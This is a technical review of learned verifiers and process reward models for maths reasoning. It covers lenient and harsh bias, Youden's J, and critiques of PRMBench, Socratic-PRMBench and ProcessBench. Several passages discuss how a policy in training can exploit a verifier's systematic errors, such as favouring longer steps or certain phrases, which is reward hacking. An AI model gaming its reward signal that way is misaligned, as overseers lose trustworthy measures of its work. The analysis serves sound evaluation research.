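# Lenient and harsh verifiers: how learned reward models accept or reject reasoning steps regardless of correctness

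## Learned verifiers, and what it means for one to be lenient or harsh

A learned verifier is a language model that judges whether a piece of work is correct. Developers either train a model for the job or prompt a general-purpose one, and it returns a score or a verdict. The work usually comes from another language model, which researchers call the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The verifier's judgements can determine which of several candidate answers a user sees, and they can serve as the reward that a policy learns from.

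A verifier is lenient if it tends to accept work whether or not the work is correct, and harsh if it tends to reject work either way. Both tendencies are forms of reward bias.

Much of the research concerns mathematics, where the policy writes its solution as a series of steps, often one per line. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an outcome reward model, which gives a single score after the last step, from a process reward model (PRM), which scores every step. One of its examples is the pair of equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. A policy that doubles the first and subtracts the second gets x = 1, and then y = 7. Another attempt falsely claims that the equations imply 10x + 9y = 25. If that attempt still ends at x = 1, y = 7, a verifier that checks only the final answer has no basis for rejecting it, but a PRM can flag the false step.

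### Two forms of process reward model

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) divides PRMs into discriminative and generative ones. A discriminative PRM is a classifier. It takes the problem and the solution so far as input, and a small added output layer produces a number between 0 and 1 for the latest step. Some versions don't use the added layer. For example, *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) converts the model's raw scores for the symbols "+" and "−" into a probability of "+".

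A generative PRM writes its judgement in words. In an example from Khalifa and colleagues, the verifier reviews a solution about a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. It recomputes the original surface area as 40, checks whether the cut changes it, finds that three faces disappear and three new ones appear, and marks each step correct. The probability that the model assigns to the word "correct" can then serve as the step's score. Verifiers that developers prompt but don't train are less reliable. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words of the instruction could move a model's benchmark score by 3 to 4 points, and that many outputs contained no usable verdict.

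Either way, the verifier outputs a number or a yes/no verdict for each step, so the same tools can measure bias in both forms.

### Two meanings of a good step

Researchers agree less on what the number should mean. Some define a good step as one free of error, as in PRM800K, a large dataset of human judgements on solution steps. Others define it as a step likely to lead to the right answer. Math-Shepherd, an automatic labelling method, estimates this likelihood by letting a model continue from the step many times and checking whether the continuations reach the correct result, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes.

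The two readings score the false line 10x + 9y = 25 differently. The first rejects it because it is an error, while the second scores it well because a strong policy recovers and finishes correctly. A sound step can also score badly on the second reading if the policy usually fails at what comes next. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats both cases as noise in automatic labels. Setlur and colleagues would not call the likelihood of success a mere stand-in for correctness, since they think a policy may need clumsy or even wrong steps to find an answer. They propose rewarding progress, meaning how much a step changes the likelihood of success.

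A PRM that accepts an error may be following its training labels. It is lenient only when judged by correctness, the standard used for the error rates below. That standard can be ambiguous after a solution's first mistake, because a later step can follow validly from a false premise. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore labels only the position of the first error.

### Threshold, error rates and Youden's J

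To turn scores into verdicts, someone has to choose a threshold. The verifier accepts a step whose score reaches the threshold and rejects a step that falls short. Comparing the verdicts with trustworthy labels yields four rates:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct steps that it rejects, so TPR + FNR = 1.
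- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong steps that it accepts.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong steps that it rejects, so FPR + TNR = 1.

Youden's J combines the true and false positive rates into one number, J = TPR − FPR. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) interpret J = 1 as a perfect verifier, J = 0 as one at chance level, and a negative J as one that accepts incorrect work at a higher rate than correct work. A verifier that accepts everything has J = 0, and so does one that rejects everything.

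Consider two invented verifiers, each tested on 100 correct and 100 wrong steps.

| | Lenient verifier | Harsh verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps accepted | 95 | 55 |
| Correct steps rejected | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong steps accepted | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong steps rejected | 55 | 95 |
| TPR / FNR | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.55 / 0.45 |
| FPR / TNR | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.05 / 0.95 |
| Youden's J | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |

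Both verifiers judge 150 of 200 steps correctly, but they err in opposite directions. Accuracy doesn't show this difference, and neither does J, which measures how much the verdicts reveal about correctness regardless of the direction of the errors. To see the direction, we need to compare FPR and FNR.

Accuracy is more misleading when most steps are correct. On 900 correct steps and 100 wrong ones, the lenient verifier scores 91% and the harsh one drops to 59%, although neither verifier has changed. Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) encountered this problem in *LUCID*, with a sample from PRM800K in which 91.6% of steps were correct. A rater that accepts every step in that sample scores 91.6% but catches no errors.

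Real verifiers of whole answers err in both directions. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language-model judges on feedback about 366 incorrect high-school programs and found a TPR above 96% but a TNR below 25%, so J cannot exceed 0.25. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting. One language-model verifier in their survey accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which makes J about 0.50. They also report an exception, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its J is about 0.59, so this harsh verifier is somewhat more informative than the lenient one, though the test sets differed.

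### Three things that go by the name of bias

**Uniform shift.** Suppose a PRM gives two wrong steps scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and two correct steps 0.6 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, it makes no mistakes. Adding 0.2 to every score moves the wrong steps to 0.4 and 0.6 and the correct ones to 0.8 and 1.0, so one wrong step now passes. FPR rises from 0 to 0.5, and J falls from 1 to 0.5. Every correct step still outscores every wrong one, so raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the error. A poor J at one threshold therefore doesn't prove that the scores themselves are poor.

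**Weak discrimination with a default verdict.** Here the verifier cannot tell some correct steps from wrong ones, and it has a habitual answer for those cases. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, give this a simple model. A judge reaches the right verdict with probability P_c. In the remaining cases it says "correct" with probability P_+, regardless of the truth. It follows that

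TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c) P_+

FPR = (1 − P_c) P_+

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves J = P_c. The two parameters separate what J alone runs together: P_c measures discrimination, and P_+ gives the direction of the default.

Thakur and colleagues fitted this model to judges of trivia answers. For Llama-2 70B they estimated P_c at 0.66 and P_+ at 0.99, which means it accepted nearly every correct answer and about a third of the wrong ones. A judge with the same P_c and a P_+ of 0.1 would accept 69% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones. Most estimates of P_+ were well above 0.5. The one clear exception was 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the study's scores, in which this judge marked eight of nine models higher than humans did.

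No choice of threshold cures a default verdict, because the cases behind it carry no information to recover. The experiments in *LUCID* come close to a direct demonstration. GPT-5-mini, rating the PRM800K steps, accepted 7.8 percentage points fewer than the human labellers did. Murugaboopathy and colleagues wrote a summary of this strictness into the prompt and had the model grade again. The gap shrank to 0.9 points and accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. On a subset with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, however, accuracy went only from 57.1% to 58.3%, a change within noise. That corresponds to a J of roughly 0.14 before and 0.17 after. The feedback made a harsh rater less harsh and hardly any better at telling steps apart. (Some of the weakness may lie in the labels, since the study counted steps that humans had marked "neutral" as unsound.)

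A uniform shift and a default verdict are easy to confuse. Thakur and colleagues liken a consistently biased judge to a very strict teacher, whose marks are too low but whose ranking of the pupils may still be right. Mistral 7B marked all nine models in their study too generously, yet its ranking of them correlated at 0.98 with the human one. Either a uniform shift or a default verdict could produce this result. A model whose true share of correct answers is s receives an average mark of FPR + J × s, which rises with s as long as J is positive, so a judge can rank whole models correctly while misjudging many individual answers. Selection and training use the verdicts on individual answers, so a good ranking of models offers little reassurance about them.

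**Errors tied to a feature.** The verifier may also respond to something other than correctness, such as a step's length or confident tone. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of length by making solution steps wordier or duplicating text, while keeping meaning and correctness fixed. The same PRM consistently gave the longer versions higher scores. Among reward models that score whole responses, *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older model rewards verbosity, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise it.

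An average over all steps may hide that a verifier is harsh on some steps and lenient on others. In *LUCID*, GPT-5-mini was 7.8 points too harsh overall but slightly lenient in the first fifth of a solution, where its acceptance rate was 2.7 points too high. In the last fifth, it accepted 59.9% of steps, while humans accepted 92.1%. It was also about 30 points too harsh on steps longer than 200 characters.

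Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's error random if, among items that are equally correct or equally wrong, it occurs regardless of their content, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response. This distinction matters most for training because a policy can learn to exploit systematic errors, for example by writing longer steps if the verifier favors them, but can't learn to exploit random ones.

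### What the scores are for

The harm a bias does depends on how the scores are used. The simplest use is best-of-N, which samples N solutions from the policy and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Setlur and colleagues note that if the policy solves a problem with probability p and the verifier is perfect, the chance of a correct result is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2 and N = 8, that is about 83%. Raising or lowering every score by the same amount does no harm here, because only the order of the scores matters. If the verifier returns only "accept" or "reject", accepting by default leaves right and wrong solutions tied. A length bias favors longer solutions. When Zheng and colleagues corrected a PRM for length and used it to choose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the selected solutions to one set of problems were 44% shorter, and accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2%.

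With a PRM, best-of-N also needs a rule for combining step scores. Zheng and colleagues use the lowest score in the solution, so one false rejection is enough to give a correct solution a low score. If errors on different steps are independent, the lenient verifier in the table above, with an FNR of 5%, will still reject at least one step in 40% of flawless ten-step solutions, and the harsh one will in nearly all of them.

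Guided search uses the verifier before solutions are complete. In beam search, a common version, the program keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, samples several possible next steps for each, scores them with the PRM and continues with only the best. If the PRM scores a correct partial solution too low, the search permanently discards it, even if it could have led to a correct answer.

In reinforcement learning the scores change the policy itself. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of G solutions to the same problem, the verifier assigns each a reward r, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each solution i:

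A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

An update then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For example, if four solutions receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the accepted solution gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58.

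Adding a constant to all four rewards changes nothing, because subtracting the mean removes it. A shift does matter if a threshold first turns the scores into verdicts, since it can then change which solutions earn the 1. If the verifier accepts or rejects all four solutions, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. When errors are random, subtracting the mean also removes the FPR, and J scales the signal that remains. Subtracting the mean does not remove errors tied to a feature of the solution. If all four solutions are wrong but the verifier accepts one because it contains a certain phrase, that solution receives the full advantage of 1.73, and the update makes the phrase more likely.

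## PRMBench: scores on correct solutions and on corrupted copies

Measuring a verifier's FPR and FNR requires steps already known to be correct or wrong, and wrong steps are harder to collect. For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) created wrong steps by deliberately introducing errors into correct solutions. They tested open PRMs and general-purpose language models available by early 2025, some dating from 2023, so their results don't describe current models.

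### Making the corrupted copies

Song and colleagues kept only the solutions in PRM800K that human labellers had found correct from beginning to end. For each problem, they gave GPT-4o the answer, the correct solution and a description of one kind of flaw, and asked it to rewrite the solution so that it contained the flaw but still looked plausible. GPT-4o also had to list the steps it had changed, the steps that were now wrong, and the reason.

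There are eight kinds of flaw:

- redundant steps
- circular reasoning, which loops back to an earlier step
- a claim that contradicts established facts
- a contradiction between two steps
- a rule that holds in some other domain but not in this one
- a falsehood stated with great confidence
- a missing condition
- a trap, meaning a true statement altered so slightly that it still looks true

A ninth category has 165 cases with no errors, so a verifier should accept every step. These cases are built from correct solutions that reach the same answer in different ways, some of them generated by the reasoning model QwQ. Each of the other eight categories has between 750 and 758 cases, and the whole benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels.

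A program discarded outputs with the wrong structure. Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees then checked 10% of the data. They judged whether each edited solution was believable and wrong in the intended way, and whether it differed from the original. Over 92% of the cases passed the first check and over 98% passed the second. Some labels may therefore be wrong, so a perfect verifier might not get full marks. Three volunteers who took the test on 450 cases scored 83.8 out of 100. The best model scored 68.8.

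### One solution and its copy

In one problem, a scoop of gelato cost 1,200 lire in Italy and $1.50 in the United States in 1992, and the task is to convert 1,000,000 lire to dollars at that rate. The original solution sets x = 1,000,000 × 1.50/1,200, simplifies 1.50/1,200 to 0.00125, and reaches x = 1,250 in step 5. The corrupted copy repeats the first five steps word for word. Step 6 then begins with "But wait" and introduces a transaction fee that raises the amount by 10%, although the problem includes no fees. The remaining steps add the 10% and give a final answer of $1,375.

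The two solutions in such a pair have the same topic, difficulty and first five steps, so a verifier can't separate the wrong step from the correct one by recognising hard problems, as it could if the wrong steps came from hard problems and the correct steps from easy ones.

The copy also has nine steps, while the original has seven. Everything after step 5 is different, including a step whose arithmetic is right if we accept the fee, so the copy doesn't isolate a single error. The phrase "But wait" appears only in the copy, and a verifier could learn to distrust the editing model's phrasing without checking the mathematics. In another example, the solver should replace x² with x + 1, but the corrupted step begins with "Incorrectly substitute", so a verifier could reject it based on the first word alone.

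GPT-4o was also allowed to change the problem. In the example for missing conditions, it replaced |x − 3| = 5 with (√(x − 3))² = 5, so that x = −2 was no longer a solution, but kept the old answer. The original and corrupted solutions in this pair therefore answer different problems.

For their headline results, Song and colleagues count the corrupted steps in the copies as wrong, and the uncorrupted steps and those in the error-free category as correct. They don't report how far a verifier's score falls between an original step and its corrupted version, which would make fuller use of the pairing.

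### Accuracy on correct and on wrong steps

The table lists the five verifiers that show the range of behaviour most clearly. The first three are PRMs, and the next two are general-purpose models that Song and colleagues prompted to act as critics. The values of J, the accuracy of Skywork-7B and the entire last row were calculated from the published figures. The last column, PRMScore, is the benchmark's own measure.

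| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Youden's J | Accuracy | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 0.17 | 83.8% | 60.0 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 0.08 | 82.0% | 54.2 |
| Skywork-7B | 30.1% | 79.7% | 0.10 | 38% | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 0.41 | 79.0% | 66.8 |
| Gemini-2-thinking | 89.0% | 49.8% | 0.39 | 82.8% | 68.8 |
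| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | 84% | 46 |

RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B accepts 95% of correct steps and 87% of wrong ones, so its verdict is very weak evidence of whether a step is correct. In the default-verdict model of Thakur and colleagues, these rates correspond to a verifier that correctly identifies 8% of steps as right or wrong and accepts 95% of the rest. GPT-4o is also lenient but discriminates far better, as it would identify 41% of steps and accept 71% of the rest.

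The accuracy column is nearly useless for telling these verifiers apart. About 2.1 of the 13.4 steps in an average case are wrong, so a program that accepts every step is right about 84% of the time. None of the five verifiers in the table reaches 84%. Two newer Qwen PRMs, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, slightly exceed it at 85.1% each.

### How PRMScore treats the two biases

PRMScore is meant to deal with this imbalance. It combines two F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

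F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Song and colleagues define PRMScore as w₁ × negative F1 + w₂ × F1. In ordinary F1, precision is the share of accepted steps that are correct, and recall is the TPR. In negative F1, precision is the share of rejected steps that are wrong, and recall is the TNR. They say they chose the weights to separate the models as much as possible, but they don't give the values. The printed scores equal the plain average of the two F1 values. For example, GPT-4o's values of 86.9 and 46.7 average to 66.8.

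A verifier that accepts everything has an F1 of about 91 on this mixture of steps and a negative F1 of 0, so its PRMScore is about 46. A verifier that rejects everything has an F1 of 0 and a negative F1 of about 27, so its PRMScore is about 14. PRMScore penalizes indiscriminate acceptance much more than accuracy does, but it still penalizes harshness more than leniency, even though neither verifier gives any information about which steps are correct.

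This also holds for verifiers that do carry information. Of the two invented verifiers in the previous section, which have the same J, the lenient one would score about 77 on PRMBench's mixture of steps and the harsh one about 57. The preference affects the real ranking as well. Gemini-2-thinking beats GPT-4o on PRMScore, although GPT-4o has the slightly higher J. (The gap is small in any case. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 68.1 and Gemini 67.8.)

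Song and colleagues write that some PRMs do worse than random guessing, which they list at 50.0. That baseline looks too high. A coin flip accepts half of the correct steps and half of the wrong ones, which on this mixture gives an F1 of about 63, a negative F1 of about 24, and a PRMScore of 43. Math-Shepherd-7B, a PRM trained on the automatic labels of the same name, scored 47.0, which is weak but above the coin-flip score.

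The share of wrong steps also affects scores on PRMBench-STEM, which extends the benchmark to physics, chemistry and biology. Song and colleagues report that PRMs do worse there, but more than a third of the steps are wrong, which lowers the score for accepting every step from 46 to about 39. If RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B kept the same TPR and TNR, this larger share of wrong steps would lower its PRMScore from 54 to about 49. Its actual score in biology was 47.0, so most of the apparent decline may come from the share of wrong steps rather than the subject.

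### Which steps count as wrong

Some steps that PRMBench labels wrong are true. In the redundancy version of the gelato problem, the solver calculates 1.50/1,200 a second time and gets 0.00125 again. A PRM is supposed to reject this repeated step. If it accepts the step, it has missed a redundancy but hasn't accepted an error, so it would be odd to call it lenient for that.

The detailed results show how much this matters. The percentages below are the shares of wrong steps that each verifier rejected.

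| Kind of flaw | RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 1.2% | 5.4% | 70.4% |
| Circular reasoning | 9.8% | 22.8% | 66.2% |
| Contradicts known facts | 16.2% | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Contradicts another step | 13.4% | 54.5% | 74.3% |
| Rule from another domain | 12.2% | 58.7% | 80.4% |
| Confident falsehood | 33.5% | 64.1% | 56.5% |
| Missing condition | 7.1% | 24.1% | 34.7% |
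| Trap | 14.9% | 44.3% | 39.3% |

Redundancy and circular reasoning account for more than a quarter of the steps labelled wrong. Without those two categories, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B would reject about 48% of wrong steps instead of 38.7%, and RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B would reject about 16% instead of 13%. Counting these steps as wrong therefore explains a fair part of the Qwen model's apparent leniency but hardly any of RLHFlow's.

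GPT-4o catches most redundant steps, but it accepts only 66.5% of the correct steps in that category, compared with 82.9% overall. Its weakest category is missing conditions. A possible reason is that the fault in such a solution may be something no step mentions, so a verifier that checks each line for a false statement may find none. GPT-4o also wrote the flaws it was tested on, so its results call for some caution.

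Labels can be questionable outside the redundancy category too. Song and colleagues print one case in full, in which the solver needs the product of two squared sines but wrongly uses the formula for a sum of sines. The benchmark marks steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but the first false equation comes in step 12, which gives the sum as √2 when it is about 1.31. Step 9 states the sum formula correctly, steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly, and step 14 is right that this doesn't help. ReasonEval-7B and Math-Shepherd-7B gave steps 9 to 11 scores between 67 and 79 out of 100. PRMBench counts these as false acceptances, although someone checking only whether each line is true would agree with both PRMs.

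The same case also contains a real failure to detect an error. Math-Shepherd-7B gave the false step 12 a score of 73.8, higher than the 72.1 it gave the true step before it. Gemini gave both steps the maximum of 100.

Leniency is an advantage in the error-free category, where a program that accepts everything would score 100. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B scored 99.8 there and ReasonEval-7B 99.5. Song and colleagues take such results as a sign that models are better at judging correct work, but a habit of accepting steps could produce the same scores. With only 165 cases, the category hardly affects the overall PRMScore, but it makes up a third of the "sensitivity" average, alongside missing conditions and traps. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B averages 68.1 on sensitivity, although it scores 49.0 on missing conditions and 55.4 on traps.

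### Two inconsistencies in the published figures

Skywork-7B looks like the clearest case of a harsh verifier in the first table above, but it is lenient in an appendix to the same paper. In the table, it accepts 30.1% of correct steps and has a PRMScore of 36.2. In the appendix, it accepts 88.5% of correct steps and rejects 42.7% of wrong ones, with a J of 0.31 and a PRMScore of 65.1. The smaller Skywork-1.5B also has a higher PRMScore in the appendix, 61.1 compared with 31.7.

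Song and colleagues don't explain the change. The higher figures appear alongside newer PRMs that are missing from the main results, which suggests that the team tested the Skywork models again later and didn't update every table. Four of the breakdowns by kind of flaw use the higher figures, and four still use the lower ones. A different threshold or a different way of reading the model's scores could have turned a harsh verifier into a lenient one, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell which it was.

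In either case, Skywork-7B is poor evidence that some PRMs are harsh. Math-Shepherd-7B is a better candidate on this benchmark, since it rejects 48.5% of correct steps and accepts 38.9% of wrong ones. But it is much less harsh than Skywork-7B appeared in its first set of results, and there is stronger evidence of harshness on other benchmarks.

The other inconsistency concerns a similarity score, which is supposed to show whether a verifier reacts to the damage at all. Song and colleagues describe it as a comparison between fully correct solutions and the corrupted test cases, and give the formula

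S = 100 − |Acc_pos − Acc_neg|

where Acc is the average step accuracy within a solution. For ReasonEval-7B, the accuracies of 95.5 and 21.2 give S = 25.7. The printed value is 91.6. For RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B the formula gives 18.0, and the printed value is 95.0. Random guessing should get 100 and has 79.4.

Computing S for each solution and then averaging doesn't solve the problem for the lenient verifiers. The average of the absolute differences can't be smaller than the difference between the averages, so this would tend to push S down, not up. (It could explain why random guessing falls short of 100, because two short runs of coin flips rarely come out equal.)

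The printed scores don't fit either if Acc_pos is the accuracy on the whole original and Acc_neg the accuracy on the whole copy. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accepts 99.8% of the correct steps and 99.3% of the wrong ones in the confident-falsehood category. It should be almost fully accurate on the originals, and its accuracy on the copies is 89.8%, so S would be about 90, but the printed value is 99.5.

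The numbers make sense if S compares the scores a verifier gives, or its acceptance rates, rather than its accuracy. A verifier that accepts nearly everything treats an original and its damaged copy almost identically, so its similarity should be close to 100. Song and colleagues also call the measure "reward similarity" and take high values as a sign that a verifier fails to separate good steps from bad. This reading of S is the most likely explanation, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

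### Early and late errors

Song and colleagues also looked at where in a solution the wrong step occurs. Errors are most common at step 5 and become rarer after that. GPT-4o and the other proprietary models detected errors about equally well at every position. PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B, improved gradually as the error came later.

A later error has more correct reasoning before it, which may help a PRM detect the inconsistency. But a PRM whose scores drift down over the course of a solution would also reject more late errors, along with more late steps that are correct. The analysis can't rule this out because it covers only wrong steps. *LUCID* found that GPT-5-mini becomes harsher in this way towards the end of solutions. The sines example is weak evidence of the same drift, because Math-Shepherd-7B scored the last step at 43.5 although the benchmark labels it correct.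 We would need the acceptance rate for correct steps at each position to decide between the two explanations.

### Step scores and best-of-8

A PRM that judges steps well should presumably also choose well between solutions. To test this, Song and colleagues had QwQ write eight solutions to each problem in MATH and the harder OlympiadBench. The researchers had each PRM score every step, then picked the solution whose step scores had the highest product. The pick counted as a success if its final answer was right.

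| PRM | PRMScore | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.4% |
| Skywork-7B | 65.1 | 75.1% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 72.7% |
| RLHFlow-8B | 54.2 | 73.0% |
| MATHMinos-7B | 54.2 | 73.7% |
| Llemma-7B | 52.0 | 72.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 74.3% |

Math-Shepherd-7B has the lowest PRMScore and the second-best selection accuracy. Song and colleagues summarise the relation between the two measures with Somers' D, which is the number of verifier pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. A pair agrees when the verifier with the higher PRMScore also has the higher selection accuracy. The seven PRMs form 21 pairs, of which ten agree and eleven disagree (the values tied at 54.2 differ before rounding), so D = (10 − 11)/21 = −0.05.

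Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs can pick right answers while missing errors in the steps, and they think this creates a risk of reward hacking. Their first point is plausible because best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so a PRM isn't penalized for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. But the result doesn't show reward hacking, because no policy was trained against these PRMs.

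The correlation could also be near zero for less interesting reasons. The seven PRMs differ by only 2.4 points in selection accuracy, so small chance differences can reorder them. With seven items, two unrelated rankings would often produce a D of 0.3 or −0.3. The Skywork problem also affects the result, since D would have been −0.52 with the older PRMScore of 36.2 for Skywork-7B. In the appendix, D is 0.28 for thirteen PRMs with two further problem sets, and −0.15 for thirteen prompted language models on a smaller sample. None of these values is strong evidence for or against a relation.

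It's also unclear how much the PRMs contributed, because Song and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a solution picked at random. If that accuracy were around 72%, all seven PRMs would be adding almost nothing to it, and there would be little reason to expect their ranking to match any other. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 88.0% of the problems, and taking the most common answer gave 56.1% accuracy, well below the result with any PRM.

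Even with more data, the two tests might disagree because they use the scores differently. PRMScore depends on a threshold, whereas best-of-8 depends only on which solution gets the highest product. A PRM that accepts nearly every step at its usual threshold can still score bad steps slightly lower, which may be enough to pick a good solution. Multiplying the scores also favours short solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, and twenty give 0.36, even if every step is correct. PRMBench doesn't measure the effect of this bias. The tests also contain different kinds of errors. QwQ made its errors while trying to solve the problems, so they may not resemble the ones GPT-4o was asked to insert.

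## Socratic-PRMBench and ProcessBench: verifiers that reject correct steps or notice errors late

PRMBench left it unclear whether any PRM is strongly harsh, because its two sets of figures for Skywork-7B contradict each other. Two other benchmarks provide more evidence. In Socratic-PRMBench, as in PRMBench, GPT-4o inserted the errors and the verifier judges every step. ProcessBench uses mistakes that language models made on their own, and the verifier must find the first one. The verifiers in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

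### Six patterns of reasoning and twenty kinds of error

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, wanted to know whether PRMs handle some kinds of reasoning better than others. They sorted solution steps into six patterns, loosely inspired by Socrates:

- transformation, which restates the problem
- decomposition, which splits it into subproblems
- regather, which collects the facts and principles needed
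- deduction, which draws a conclusion from a premise
- verification, which checks earlier steps
- integration, which combines earlier conclusions into a new one

Each pattern has two to six error types, twenty in total. For example, a decomposition can leave out a necessary subproblem, and a verification step can replace one mistake with another.

To get solutions in this form, the team fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 solutions that GPT-4o had rewritten into labelled steps. This model then solved problems from four mathematics datasets. The team kept a solution if its final answer was right and GPT-4o judged every step correct. GPT-4o then rewrote each of these solutions to include an error of a chosen type. The benchmark has 2,995 flawed solutions, which average 8.7 steps, of which 3.0 are wrong.

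Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether each rewritten solution looked plausible and contained the intended type of error, and 92.7% passed. Three volunteers applied the same criteria to a random 10% of the data and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because it would have been about 86% even if Gemini and the volunteers had each passed 92.7% of the cases at random.

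### Which way the verifiers lean

Li and colleagues report the accuracy of eight verifiers on correct and on wrong steps. The first four are PRMs, and the other four are language models prompted to act as critics. The values of J were calculated from the published figures.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Accuracy | PRMScore | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 87.3% | 35.7% | 69.6% | 61.9 | 0.23 |
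| Skywork-7B | 22.7% | 93.0% | 44.5% | 43.6 | 0.16 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 73.3% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.4 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 90.8% | 42.9% | 74.5% | 68.0 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 57.5% | 74.6% | 70.8 | 0.41 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.9% | 63.1% | 76.8% | 73.8 | 0.47 |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 69.0% | 78.0% | 75.7 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 62.8% | 76.5% | 73.5 | 0.46 |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0 | 0 |

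Skywork-7B is the only harsh verifier here, rejecting 77% of correct steps. The other three PRMs lean towards acceptance, though Math-Shepherd-7B does so only mildly, and it leaned towards rejection on PRMBench. The direction of a verifier's bias can therefore change with the test set.

All four language models lean towards acceptance. They accept nearly the same share of correct steps, but o3-mini catches 69.0% of the wrong ones and GPT-4o only 57.5%. GPT-4o's rates for correct and wrong steps are both within one percentage point of its rates on PRMBench.

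As on PRMBench, some of the apparent leniency comes from counting redundant steps as errors. Four of the twenty error types are redundancies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has a PRMScore of 96.9 on unsound integration steps but 56.9 on redundant ones.

### Flags that come after the error

Li and colleagues also compared where errors occur with where verifiers report them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini tended to flag steps after the actual errors, while Math-Shepherd-7B tended to flag steps before them.

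Noticing an error late can count as two mistakes. Suppose step 3 of a solution contains a false equation, and the verifier accepts it but rejects step 5. Accepting step 3 is a false positive. If step 5 is sound, for instance because it only recalls a valid formula, rejecting it is a false negative. The delay then raises both error rates, so the verifier looks both more lenient and harsher. If step 5 relies on the false equation and the benchmark also labels that step wrong, rejecting it is correct, and the only mistake is accepting step 3.

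However, the comparison doesn't prove that individual flags are late. Almost all the verifiers did worse on transformation, decomposition and regather errors, which come early. On average, the first wrong step is step 1.5 for transformation errors and step 7.2 for integration errors. Suppose half of all solutions go wrong at step 2 and half at step 7, and a verifier catches 40% of the early errors and 80% of the late ones, always at the right step. The average error is at step 4.5 and the average flag at step 5.3, although no flag is late. To show a delay, Li and colleagues would need to report the distance between error and flag within each solution.

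They take Math-Shepherd's early flags as a sign that it rejects correct steps, especially at the beginning of a solution. But if they counted only the first flag in each solution, the flags could cluster early even if Math-Shepherd were no harsher there. If a verifier rejects 27% of correct steps at every position and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one of the first three correct steps in about 61% of solutions.

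### ProcessBench and its score

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, used errors that models had made themselves instead of inserting them. (This is a different team from the Zheng and colleagues of *CoLD*.) They collected 3,400 solutions that twelve Qwen and Llama models had written for grade-school problems from GSM8K and harder ones from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution. The team dropped about 30% of the solutions because no three of up to five annotators agreed. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also excludes many of the cases that experts find hard to judge.

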